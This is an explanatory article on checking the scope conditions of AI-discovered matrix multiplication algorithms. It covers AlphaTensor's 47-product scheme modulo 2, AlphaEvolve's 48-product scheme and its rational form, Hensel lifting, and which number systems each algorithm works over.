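# Checking the hidden scope conditions of AI-discovered algorithms and mathematical results

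## What a search for algorithms checks and what it leaves open

An automated search for algorithms generates candidate procedures, tests each one and keeps those with the best scores. Since 2022, searches that use neural networks and large language models have found algorithms and mathematical constructions better than any previously known. The test measures a few chosen quantities, but whether the result is useful, or even true, in the setting where it is applied can depend on things the test didn't measure, such as the kind of numbers involved or the precision of the machine.

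Much of the evidence comes from matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The product of two n×n matrices A and B is the matrix C whose entry in row i and column j is aᵢ₁b₁ⱼ + aᵢ₂b₂ⱼ + … + aᵢₙbₙⱼ. Computing C this way takes n³ multiplications, or 8 for 2×2 matrices and 64 for 4×4. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that 7 are enough for 2×2 matrices, and applying his method twice gives 49 for 4×4. In 2022 DeepMind's system AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47 for 4×4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, from the same company (now Google DeepMind), found one that takes 48 for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, which have the form x + y√−1.

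### Strassen's seven products

Strassen's method starts by computing seven products. In each of them a sum or difference of entries of A multiplies a sum or difference of entries of B, and sometimes the "sum" is a single entry. Heule, Kauers and Seidl (2019), in *New ways to multiply 3 x 3-matrices*, number the products like this:

```
M₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
M₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁
M₃ = a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂)
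M₄ = a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁)
M₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂
M₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
M₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)
```

Adding and subtracting the seven products then gives the four entries of C:

```
c₁₁ = M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇
c₁₂ = M₃ + M₅
c₂₁ = M₂ + M₄
c₂₂ = M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆
```

It is hard to see how anyone would think of these formulas, but checking them is easy. Take c₁₁, which by definition should equal a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. Multiplying out the four products in its formula gives:

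```
 M₁ =  a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₂₂b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₂
 M₄ =  a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₁₁
−M₅ = −a₁₁b₂₂ − a₁₂b₂₂
 M₇ =  a₁₂b₂₁ + a₁₂b₂₂ − a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₂₂
```

Ten of the twelve terms cancel in pairs, leaving a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. In every term, the entry of A stays to the left of the entry of B. Recursion depends on this order, for reasons given in the next pages.

A bilinear algorithm is any method of this form: it multiplies sums of entries of A by sums of entries of B, then adds up the products to get the entries of C. Three tables of coefficients describe it completely. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, call them L, R and P, for left, right and product. Each row of L lists how much of each entry of A goes into one product, each row of R does the same for B, and each column of P lists how much of that product goes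 into each entry of C. For Strassen's method the tables are:

| Product | Row of L (a₁₁, a₁₂, a₂₁, a₂₂) | Row of R (b₁₁, b₁₂, b₂₁, b₂₂) | Column of P (c₁₁, c₁₂, c₂₁, c₂₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| M₂ | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, −1 |
| M₃ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| M₄ | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| M₅ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −1, 1, 0, 0 |
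| M₆ | −1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| M₇ | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

If a and b are the entries of A and B written as lists, the whole algorithm is C = P·((L·a) ∘ (R·b)), where ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The counts 7, 47, 48 and 49 cover only the multiplications in ∘, not those by fixed coefficients in L, R or P, even when a coefficient such as 1/8 requires some work from the machine.

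The rank of matrix multiplication, for a given matrix size and number system, is the smallest number of products an exact bilinear algorithm can use. For 2×2 matrices the rank is 7, and Shmuel Winograd proved in 1971 that 6 products are not enough. A new algorithm that uses fewer products than earlier ones gives an upper bound on the rank, but it does not show whether an even smaller number would work.

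### What it means for the coefficients to be correct

The hand check of c₁₁ was an exercise in adding up coefficients, and the same exercise works for any L, R and P. Pick one entry x of A, one entry y of B and one entry z of C. The amount of the term xy that ends up in z is a sum over all the products r. The algorithm is correct exactly when, for every choice of x, y and z,

Σᵣ L(r, x) · R(r, y) · P(z, r) = 1 if xy is a term in the definition of z, and 0 otherwise.

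Mathematicians call these the Brent equations, after Brent's *Algorithms for Matrix Multiplication* (1970). For 2×2 matrices there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 of them, and the hand check covered the sixteen that concern c₁₁. In the one for x = a₂₂ and y = b₂₂, M₁ contributes 1 · 1 · 1, M₇ contributes (−1) · 1 · 1, and the other five products contribute nothing, so the total is 0, as required. For 3×3 matrices and 23 products, Heule and colleagues count 729 equations in 621 unknown coefficients. For 4×4 matrices and 48 products, the same counting gives 4,096 equations in 2,304 unknowns.

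The equations contain only coefficients, so a scheme that satisfies them multiplies every pair of matrices correctly and doesn't need to be tested on samples. A computer can check 4,096 sums almost instantly. Solving the equations takes far longer. Heule and colleagues used about 35 years of computing time on the 3×3 case, for which they found more than 13,000 new schemes with 23 products. Automated search is very well suited to problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check, which is a large part of why matrix multiplication became a showpiece for it.

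Whether a sum equals its required value depends on the arithmetic used, since 3 equals 1 modulo 2. In *A 55-Addition Rank-23 Scheme for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication via Exact Two-Sided Minimization* (2026), a list of 621 zeros and ones satisfies all 729 equations modulo 2. To get an algorithm for ordinary integers, a second search then has to choose a plus or minus sign for each of the 175 nonzero coefficients, and the result is checked again over the integers.

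### Why a small saving changes the power of n

Strassen's method is not worthwhile for a single pair of 2×2 matrices of ordinary numbers, because it saves one multiplication but needs 18 additions instead of 4. The gain comes from recursion. The method splits each large matrix into four blocks and treats each block as a single entry. Strassen's formulas still hold for blocks because they never rely on ab = ba, which is false for matrices in general. Multiplying two large matrices then takes seven multiplications of half-size matrices instead of eight, and each of the seven can be done the same way.

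Brent derives the cost for any starting algorithm. Suppose that a bilinear algorithm multiplies q×q matrices with t products and s additions, and let v(k) be the number of multiplications it takes for matrices of size n = qᵏ. One more level of recursion means t multiplications of blocks one level smaller, so v(k+1) = t · v(k), and therefore v(k) = tᵏ. Because k is the logarithm of n to base q, tᵏ is the same as n raised to the power log_q t. The additions w(k) obey w(k+1) = t · w(k) + s · q²ᵏ, which works out to

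w(k) = s · (tᵏ − q²ᵏ) / (t − q²).

The number of additions therefore grows with the same power of n as the number of multiplications, and s affects only the constant factor. With Strassen's values (q = 2, t = 7, s = 18), multiplications and additions together total 7 · 7ᵏ − 6 · 4ᵏ, or roughly 7n^2.807.

So the power depends only on the block size and the number of products. Seven products for 2×2 blocks give log₂ 7 ≈ 2.807. Forty-nine products for 4×4 blocks give the same power, because this is Strassen's method applied twice, and 48 give log₄ 48 ≈ 2.792. That improvement is modest at a realistic size. For n = 1,024, with recursion down to single numbers, the 49-product method takes 282,475,249 multiplications and the 48-product method takes 254,803,968, about 10 percent fewer. Working from the definition would take 1,073,741,824.

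Theorists also study the exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, which is the lowest power that any algorithm can reach, up to arbitrarily small margins. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that an OpenAI preprint of 24 November 2026 puts ω at exactly 9/4, with a partial machine-checked proof. The result concerns a theoretical model of arithmetic circuits, and 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that it makes no existing chip faster.

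### How AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve search

People have used computers on the Brent equations almost from the beginning. Brent wrote a program that started from random coefficients and reduced the sum of the squared errors in the equations step by step. He tried it with 48 products for 4×4 matrices, but each iteration took 18 seconds and convergence was slow, so for lack of computer time he went back to smaller problems.

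Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the problem into a game for one player. The board is a three-dimensional table called the matrix multiplication tensor. It holds the right-hand sides of the Brent equations, with one cell for every combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of C. On each move, the player chooses one product, specified by a row of L, a row of R and a column of P, and subtracts its contribution from the table. When every cell is zero, the moves form a correct algorithm with one product per move. AlphaTensor, the program that plays this game, is based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. A neural network proposes moves and a tree search looks ahead. In most of the interesting cases, there are more than 10¹² possible moves at each turn.

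The player received a reward of −1 for every move. If it reached the move limit before emptying the table, it also received a penalty equal to an upper bound on the number of further products the remainder would need. Coefficients had to come from a fixed list, such as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which kept floating-point error out of the search. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that the search can therefore miss good algorithms with coefficients outside the list.

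The reward did not account for additions, data movement or the effect of rounding on the answer. Fawzi and colleagues say they did not consider numerical stability or energy use. Their one experiment on running time is the best evidence in the paper of how much a count of products leaves out. They added a term to the reward for the measured time to multiply matrices of size 8,192 on a particular chip, either an Nvidia V100 graphics processor or a Google TPU v2. AlphaTensor then found algorithms that ran faster than Strassen's method applied twice, although they had the same theoretical complexity and would have tied with it under the original reward. Some of them used more additions than Strassen's, but the compiler could merge their individual operations more efficiently. An algorithm tuned for one of the two chips did less well on the other.

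AlphaEvolve improves the program that searches for L, R and P. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the system as a loop with two parts. A generator, which is a large language model, takes some of the better programs from a population and alters them. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs each altered program and scores it. For matrix multiplication, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system started from a standard gradient-based optimiser, similar to Brent's 1970 program but much faster. Google's Gemini models then rewrote large parts of the optimiser, including the choice of starting values and the formula for the error. The version printed in the paper took 15 successive alterations.

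The evaluator ran each program on a set of matrix sizes from many random starting points. It scored the program on the lowest number of products reached for each size and the share of starting points that reached it. It also rounded every coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer, so that the resulting algorithm was exact. By this measure, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 14 matrix sizes, including 4×4.

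This score did not include the number system. The code printed by Novikov and colleagues shows that the starting program already stored its coefficients as complex numbers, and the 48-product algorithm has complex coefficients. Dumas and colleagues later showed that an equivalent with rational coefficients exists. The score also left out additions, rounding error and running time. The language models did add a penalty on large coefficients, with the word "stability" in the comment beside it, but the penalty only guided the optimiser. A program that reached 48 products with awkward coefficients scored as well as one that reached 48 just as often with simple ones.

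A search needs a score that a computer can calculate repeatedly without help. AlphaEvolve accepts several scores at once, but it is hard to know in advance what to specify, so it would be unfair to call these gaps careless. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, found that the experts spent many months discovering the "hidden constraints" that guided the system toward valid solutions.

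### Scope conditions, and seven questions about them

A scope condition must hold for a result to be true or useful. Examples are "the entries are complex numbers" and "n is at least 10,000". Some scope conditions are stated in the theorem, others in a footnote, and some have never been written down. Brent stated two in 1970. A practical method for multiplying matrices needs rational coefficients, and most of them should be zero if the method is to be fast for reasonably small matrices. The number of products a method uses does not determine whether it meets either condition.

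The following questions apply to any result a machine has found. The answer to any of them can be disappointing even when the search score is perfect.

- Which numbers does it work over? The scoring program evaluates its equations in one number system, and sums that come out right there can come out wrong in another. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* reported this caveat about AlphaTensor's 47 products, which are valid only modulo 2.

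- Is it exact or approximate? If the scoring program accepts any error below some threshold, an approximate scheme gets the same mark as an exact one. When Brent tried 25 products for 3×3 matrices, the error had fallen to 0.183 after 33 iterations and was still creeping down, and a number like that cannot by itself settle whether an exact solution lies at the end.

- How accurate is it on a machine that rounds? Rounding error depends on the sizes and positions of the coefficients, while the score depends on how many products there are. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) improves the accuracy and keeps the 48 products.

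- How costly is it on a machine? A count of multiplications leaves out the additions and the time spent moving data in and out of memory. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gets the 4×4 case down to 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, and expressly makes no claim of a measured gain in running time.

- From what size does it pay? A lower power of n guarantees a win only for sufficiently large n, and "sufficiently large" may lie beyond anything a computer can store. Strassen's method itself began to pay at about n = 110 for real matrices on the IBM machine that Brent used, and at about n = 60 for complex ones.

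- Which formal statement does the proof establish? A proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, certifies the theorem exactly as somebody typed it in, and the typed theorem can be narrower than the announced one. With a partial machine-checked proof, like the one for ω = 9/4, a reader also has to find out which part the machine checked.

- New compared with what? The score ranks candidates by their number of products, so it stays the same whether or not somebody else got there first or a different kind of method does better. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement of the 48-product algorithm, compares it with Strassen's as "previously known as the best in this setting", and a good deal hangs on the last three words. Novikov and colleagues mention in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, though these do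 not work recursively on larger matrices. Dumas and colleagues note that an earlier publication had announced a result similar to AlphaEvolve's.

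## Finding out which number systems the algorithm works over

A programmer whose matrices hold real numbers or integers can't tell from the headline counts whether DeepMind's algorithms are useful to them. AlphaTensor's 47-product algorithm is correct only modulo 2, and AlphaEvolve's 48-product algorithm came with complex coefficients. To find out more, the programmer has to look at the tables L, R and P.

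A ring is a number system that allows addition, subtraction and multiplication. A field is a ring that also has commutative multiplication (ab = ba) and allows division by anything except zero. The rational, real and complex numbers are fields. The integers are a ring but not a field, because 1/2 is not an integer. Square matrices of a given size are also a ring but not a field, because ab and ba can differ. The characteristic of a ring is the smallest number of 1s that add up to 0, or 0 if no number of 1s does. Arithmetic modulo 2 has characteristic 2, arithmetic modulo 6 has characteristic 6, and the integers, rationals, reals and complex numbers all have characteristic 0.

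A bilinear algorithm works over a ring if the ring contains its coefficients and the Brent equations hold there.

### Testing the equations and reading the coefficients

The check has four steps:

1. Work out every Brent equation in exact arithmetic, keeping fractions and roots as symbols, and subtract the required 0 or 1. If every difference is zero, the algorithm is correct over any ring that contains its coefficients.
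2. If some differences are not zero and the coefficients are integers, find the largest number that divides all the differences. The algorithm is correct modulo that number and its divisors, and modulo nothing else.
3. List every denominator, root and complex unit among the coefficients. Each one is a condition on the ring.
4. Make sure that no step swaps the order of a product.

A small failure shows why the second step matters. Strassen's formula for the top right entry is c₁₂ = M₃ + M₅, where M₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and M₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂. Suppose that somebody replaces the minus by a plus:

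```
a₁₁(b₁₂ + b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + 2a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂
```

The correct answer is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, so the difference is 2a₁₁b₂₂. Because this difference is zero modulo 2, the formula is correct modulo 2 but wrong over the integers. If all the entries are 1, for example, it gives 4 instead of 2. The same thing happens if every minus in Strassen's method becomes a plus. The formula for c₁₁ then gives a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁ plus twice a sum of five unwanted terms. A scoring program that worked modulo 2 would accept this version as fully correct.

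An algorithm that fails in exact arithmetic is much less likely to pass a test modulo a larger prime. With 48 products and coefficients of −1, 0 and 1, no difference can be larger than 49 in size, so a difference that is zero modulo 53 must be zero. One test modulo 53 is therefore as good as exact arithmetic for such an algorithm. No number of tests modulo 2 can settle the question.

The next check is for denominators. A coefficient of 1/2 requires the ring to contain a number that gives 1 when doubled. Modulo 9, that number is 5, because 2 · 5 = 10 ≡ 1. Modulo 2, no such number exists, because doubling anything gives 0.

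Roots and complex units work similarly. The complex unit i is a number whose square is −1, and some finite systems contain such a number. Modulo 5, the number 2 is one, since 2² = 4 = −1. Formulas written with i and 1/2 therefore work modulo 5 once you replace i with 2 and 1/2 with 3. Modulo 7, no square equals −1, so the same formulas cannot be evaluated. Some algorithms use other roots, such as √161, which appears in the coefficients of Alexey Smirnov's 104-product method for multiplying a 4×4 matrix by a 4×9 matrix. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026) prove in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* that no change of basis removes this root.

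Publishers of an algorithm can help by writing its coefficients in a form that shows these conditions. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, an entry in the research group's collection of open problems, requires each coefficient to be either an exact fraction or a polynomial in a symbol t with rational coefficients, along with an equation that t satisfies. For an algorithm with complex units, the equation would be t² + 1 = 0. The format does not accept decimals, not even 0.5.

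### AlphaTensor's 47 products and the problem of lifting

AlphaTensor's 47-product algorithm has coefficients 0 and 1, which every ring contains, and its equations hold whenever 1 + 1 = 0. So it works in every ring of characteristic 2, including the 256-element field that AES encryption uses. It can also be applied recursively, because it keeps the order of the factors in every product.

Researchers often search modulo 2 on purpose. According to *Fast Matrix Multiplication via Ternary Meta Flip Graphs* (2025), the fastest search methods work modulo 2, although most useful algorithms need integer or rational coefficients. To get those coefficients, researchers usually use Hensel lifting, which turns a solution modulo 2 into one modulo 4, then modulo 8, and so on.

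*Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (Perminov, 2026) describes the procedure. The first round adds an unknown multiple of 2 to each coefficient and requires the Brent equations to hold modulo 4. When the brackets are multiplied out, any term with two or more unknowns has a factor of 4 and vanishes, which leaves a system of linear equations. If the system has a solution, the next round adds unknown multiples of 4 and requires the equations to hold modulo 8. After each round, the program tries to replace the coefficients with simple fractions. Modulo 16, for example, 11 could stand for 1/3, because 3 · 11 = 33 ≡ 1.

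The damaged formula for c₁₂ is a good example, because lifting repairs it. The coefficient of b₂₂ in M₃ is 1 where it should be −1. Adding 2 makes it 3, and the formula becomes

```
a₁₁(b₁₂ + 3b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + 4a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂
```

which is right modulo 4. Adding 4 makes the coefficient 7, which is right modulo 8, and the next value is 15. The numbers 1, 3, 7 and 15 are all −1 in their own systems, so the simplest reconstruction is −1, and the missing minus sign has returned.

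Lifting fails if the linear system has no solution. A failure in the first round proves that no algorithm with integer coefficients reduces to the given one modulo 2. A failure in a later round is less conclusive, because the systems usually have many solutions and an earlier choice may have caused it. The choice of solution also affects how useful the result is. Perminov first tries to keep every 0 as 0 and to turn every 1 into 1 or −1, and drops these constraints only if they make the system unsolvable. *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions for Matrix Multiplication* (2026) adds equations that keep the zeros in place. It also mentions several cases in which one lift gave fractions with long numerators and denominators, while another lift of the same scheme used only −1, 0 and 1.

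*Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes* (2025) reports that several schemes from earlier searches modulo 2 provably do not lift. In one earlier collection, only some candidates lifted to the rationals, and fewer still to the integers. Symmetric schemes lifted much more often. In *Consequences of the Moosbauer-Poole Algorithms* (2025), the best schemes found modulo 2 for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix use 74 products, but none of them lift. None of those with 75 products lift either, but some with 76 do, so integer coefficients required two extra products in that search.

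Presumably nobody has lifted AlphaTensor's 47-product algorithm to the integers or rationals. Such a lift would also work over the complex numbers, and in August 2026 Epoch AI still listed finding a 47-product algorithm over the complex numbers as an unsolved problem. One may still exist, and Epoch AI considers it unlikely that 48 is the best possible.

Lifting from modulo 2 also can't produce every rational algorithm. A fraction with an even denominator has no meaning modulo 2, so an algorithm that needs 1/2 has no counterpart there. *EPOCH* (2026) tries to go in the opposite direction, from rational coefficients to arithmetic modulo 2, and powers of 2 in the denominators are an obstacle there too. Its method solves an exact linear system at each stage and, when the system has no solution, keeps a checkable proof of that. This obstacle affects the 48-product algorithm for 4×4 matrices, which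 has powers of 2 in its denominators.

### How the 48 products became rational

An algorithm with complex coefficients multiplies real matrices correctly. Novikov and colleagues say so in a note to their table of results. *New 4x4 algorithm found*, a thread on the Julia programming language's forum, quotes the note. In it, they list three cases in which AlphaEvolve's algorithms use complex multiplications: 4×4 by 4×4, 4×4 by 4×8, and 3×4 by 4×7.

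Even if A and B are real, the sums that L and R form are generally complex, and multiplying two complex numbers takes three or four real multiplications. For real matrices of size 1,024, the 254,803,968 products of the recursive algorithm could therefore require about 764 million real multiplications at three each, or 1,019 million at four each, compared with 282 million for Strassen's method.

Dumas and colleagues removed the complex numbers with a change of basis. The idea is quite simple. For any three invertible matrices U, V and W,

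AB = U · (U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) · W⁻¹,

because V cancels V⁻¹ in the middle and U and W cancel at the ends. So one can run an existing algorithm on U⁻¹AV and V⁻¹BW instead of A and B, and then undo the transformation. The entries of U⁻¹AV are fixed combinations of entries of A, which means that the extra work can go straight into the table L. The changes to B go into R, and the final correction goes into P. The result is another bilinear algorithm with the same number of products and different coefficients.

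To show how misleading coefficients can be, Dumas and colleagues put Strassen's algorithm into complex disguise. They let V and W be the identity and choose U with 1 and i on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The second row of A then arrives multiplied by −i, and the second row of the answer has to be multiplied by i at the end. Two of the seven products and the entry they produce become:

```
N₂  = (−i·a₂₁ − i·a₂₂) b₁₁
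N₄  = −i·a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁)
c₂₁ = i·(N₂ + N₄)
```

The terms in a₂₂b₁₁ cancel and the remaining factors i · (−i) equal 1, so c₂₁ = a₂₁b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₁, as required. Anyone who saw only these formulas might well think the method needed complex numbers.

This would not be a concern for 2×2 matrices, because de Groote proved in the 1970s that a change of basis turns any 7-product algorithm into Strassen's. No such theorem covers 48-product algorithms for 4×4 matrices, so Dumas and colleagues had to search for a suitable U, V and W.

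The algorithm's symmetries made the search smaller. Some changes of basis only shuffle the 48 products among themselves. A group of 32 such symmetries splits the products into two families, one of 16 and one of 32, and applying the symmetries to any one product generates its whole family. Four of the symmetries generate the whole group. Applying a rational symmetry to a rational product gives another rational product, so a change of basis that makes these four symmetries and one product from each family rational makes all 48 products rational.

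The transformation has complex entries in U and V and leaves W as the identity. In the resulting algorithm, every coefficient of an entry of A or B is −1, 0 or 1. For example, one of the 48 products is (−a₁₃ + a₂₃ + a₃₃ + a₄₃)(b₁₂ + b₃₂), which is multiplied by 1/2 when it goes into the output. The only denominators are 2, 4 and 8, and they all appear in the output coefficients.

The same technique worked for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix. AlphaEvolve had reduced the number of products from 66 to 63 using complex coefficients, and Dumas and colleagues found an equivalent 63-product algorithm with rational coefficients. The remaining case in Novikov and colleagues' note, multiplying a 4×4 matrix by a 4×8 matrix, needs no new transformation. The 4×8 matrix is two 4×4 matrices side by side, so running the rational 4×4 algorithm twice gives the result with 96 products.

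### Why Kaporin's 48 stays complex

Igor Kaporin published another algorithm over the complex numbers with 48 products in 2024. Moran and colleagues prove that, unlike AlphaEvolve's, it has no rational version. They developed a test that either constructs a rational version of an algorithm or shows that none exists, whereas Dumas and colleagues had relied on symmetry and educated guesses.

The test starts by writing the coefficients of product j as three 4×4 matrices: Lⱼ for the entries of A, Rⱼ for those of B, and Pⱼ, transposed, for the output. A change of basis with invertible matrices X, Y and Z replaces them by

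X Lⱼ Y⁻¹, Y Rⱼ Z⁻¹ and Z Pⱼ X⁻¹.

Multiplying the three matrices cancels Y and Z, so Mⱼ = LⱼRⱼPⱼ becomes X Mⱼ X⁻¹. If the new coefficients are all real, then so are these 48 matrices. The question now involves one unknown matrix instead of three, and it is whether some X makes every X Mⱼ X⁻¹ real.

A real matrix equals its own complex conjugate, which is the matrix with i replaced by −i everywhere. Writing a bar for the conjugate and S for X̄⁻¹X, one can turn this into two conditions that no longer mention X:

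S Mⱼ = M̄ⱼ S for every j, and S S̄ = I.

The first condition is a system of linear equations in the entries of S, which a computer can solve exactly. If no solution also satisfies the second condition, a real version is impossible. If a solution does, the rows of a suitable X are the vectors x with x̄S = x, which can also be found by linear algebra. The procedure then repeats for Y and Z, with the products taken in the orders RⱼPⱼLⱼ and PⱼLⱼRⱼ.

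For AlphaEvolve's algorithm, the linear system has one solution S, up to a constant factor. S has 1, i, i and 1 on the diagonal from top right to bottom left, and zeros elsewhere. It satisfies S S̄ = I, and the procedure gives a rational algorithm. Moran and colleagues found no suitable S for Kaporin's algorithm. This rules out a real version, and therefore a rational one, since every rational number is real.

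It may seem odd that this can fail at all. A pair of 2×2 matrices shows how it happens:

```
J = |  0  1 |      K = | i   0 |
    | −1  0 |          | 0  −i |
```

J is already real, and a change of basis turns K into J, so each has a real form on its own. But the only matrices S that satisfy the linear equations for both are multiples of J. Since J times its own conjugate is −I, S S̄ is a negative multiple of I for every nonzero S, and no single X makes both matrices real. An algorithm has 48 matrices that must become real together, so such conflicts can arise in many ways.

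The theorem covers one algorithm and the forms it takes under a change of basis. It doesn't show that 48 products require complex numbers, since the algorithm of Dumas and colleagues is a counterexample. It does imply that AlphaEvolve's algorithm is not Kaporin's in another basis, because a change of basis can make one of them real but not the other. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) makes the same distinction in a footnote on Kaporin's earlier result.

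A positive answer from the test comes with a caveat, because the products Mⱼ can be real while the separate factors are not. Moran and colleagues give the example of three matrices with diagonals (i, 1), (−i, 1) and (1, 1), whose product is the identity. They prove that this can't invalidate the result if S is unique up to a constant and a rational version exists, which covers the cases they studied. Checking the new coefficients against the Brent equations settles the question whether or not those conditions hold.

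### "Not characteristic 2" and "contains an inverse of 2"

In their abstract, Dumas and colleagues first describe the rational algorithm as valid over any ring except those of characteristic 2, and in the next sentence as valid over any ring that contains an inverse of 2. The second description is the right one. The two are equivalent for fields, where 2 has an inverse unless it is zero, but not for rings in general.

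The integers modulo 6 have characteristic 6, so the first description would allow them. But doubling a number modulo 6 gives 0, 2 or 4, never 1, so 1/2 does not exist and most of the output coefficients are undefined. Programmers meet the same problem much more often with 64-bit integers that wrap around on overflow. Their arithmetic is modulo 2⁶⁴, where doubling a number never gives 1 either.

Multiplying all the output coefficients by 8 clears the denominators, so the algorithm uses only integer coefficients but returns 8C instead of C. With integers of unlimited size, dividing by 8 recovers C exactly. With 64-bit wraparound, 8C modulo 2⁶⁴ determines C only modulo 2⁶¹, so the top three bits of each entry are lost, and each further level of recursion loses three more. A program could carry extra bits to compensate, but this would reduce the saving. Modulo 6, the product 8C equals 2C, which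 determines C modulo 3 but not whether its entries are odd or even.

Later versions have fewer awkward coefficients but the same restriction. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026) use only four halvings in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4×4×4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, and state that the algorithm works over rings that contain an inverse of 2.

A family of 48-product algorithms has the same limitation. Li, Wang and Hu wrote down a version with an adjustable parameter t, whose coefficients involve integers, 1/2, t and 1/t. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (2026) proves several properties of the family for every nonzero t in every field whose characteristic is not 2. Covering so many fields at once takes care, because two expressions with no common factor can still both be zero in some of them. For example, a proof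 that needs at least one of 3 and t − 1 to be nonzero doesn't cover t = 1 in characteristic 3. The paper therefore uses expressions that are products of powers of 2 and t, up to sign, which are zero only if the characteristic is 2 or t is zero.

### The record for integer coefficients

The rational algorithm can therefore multiply integer matrices, with a division at the end. It is harder to determine whether 48 products are enough when every coefficient must be an integer. An algorithm with only integer coefficients would work over every ring, including the integers modulo 6 and 64-bit wraparound arithmetic.

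No change of basis gives AlphaEvolve's 63-product or 48-product algorithm all-integer coefficients. Moran and colleagues show this with the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which doesn't change when M becomes X M X⁻¹. If a change of basis made all the coefficients integers, the matrices Mⱼ and all their products would become integer matrices, so their traces would be integers. In the 63-product algorithm, the trace of a single Mⱼ is already a fraction. In the 48-product algorithm, every Mⱼ has trace 1 or 2, but two of them have a product with trace 1/2. Moving a factor of 2 from one table to another doesn't help either, because it leaves every Mⱼ unchanged.

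This test can rule out an integer version but cannot prove that one exists. A 26-product algorithm for 2×4 by 4×4 matrices has integer traces for all single matrices and all pairs, but not for all products of three. Moran and colleagues list as an open problem finding a condition that would also guarantee an integer version. The proof covers only algorithms that can be obtained from AlphaEvolve's by a change of basis. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* concludes that there are infinitely many 48-product algorithms in characteristic 0, no two of them equivalent.

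Direct searches for integer coefficients have not filled the gap. Perminov searched 680 matrix formats by repeated small rewrites, mostly flips, which exchange parts of two products that share a factor. For 93 formats whose best known algorithm had needed fractions or larger integers, the program found an equally good one that uses only −1, 0 and 1. For another 68, it replaced fractions with integers. The 4×4 by 4×4 case is in neither list, though 4×4 by 4×11, with 130 products, is in one of them. The best known algorithms for 287 formats, or 42 percent, still use fractions.

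The structure of the known algorithms partly explains this. No two of the 48 products in the family with parameter t share a factor that would permit a flip, so a search of this kind cannot leave them by flips alone. It would first have to add a product and then find a way to reduce the number of products again.

That leaves 49 multiplications as the apparent record for integer coefficients. Strassen's method applied twice achieves this with coefficients of −1, 0 and 1, and it works over every ring. The FMM Catalogue's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* gives 48 as the best known count and presents the rational version, so someone who reads only the number could easily miss that integer arithmetic without division by 2 still takes one more multiplication.

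| Number system | Products for 4×4 matrices | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Modulo 2, and other rings where 1 + 1 = 0 | 47 | AlphaTensor |
| Rational, real and complex numbers | 48 | AlphaEvolve's algorithm in rational form |
| Integers modulo an odd number | 48 | The same, since 2 has an inverse |
| Integers, with division by 8 at the end | 48 | The same, with denominators cleared |
| Integers, with integer coefficients and no division | 49 | Strassen's method applied twice |
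| Integers modulo 6 | 48 | AlphaTensor's coefficients modulo 2 combined with the rational algorithm's modulo 3 |
| Integers modulo 2⁶⁴ | 49 | Strassen's method applied twice |

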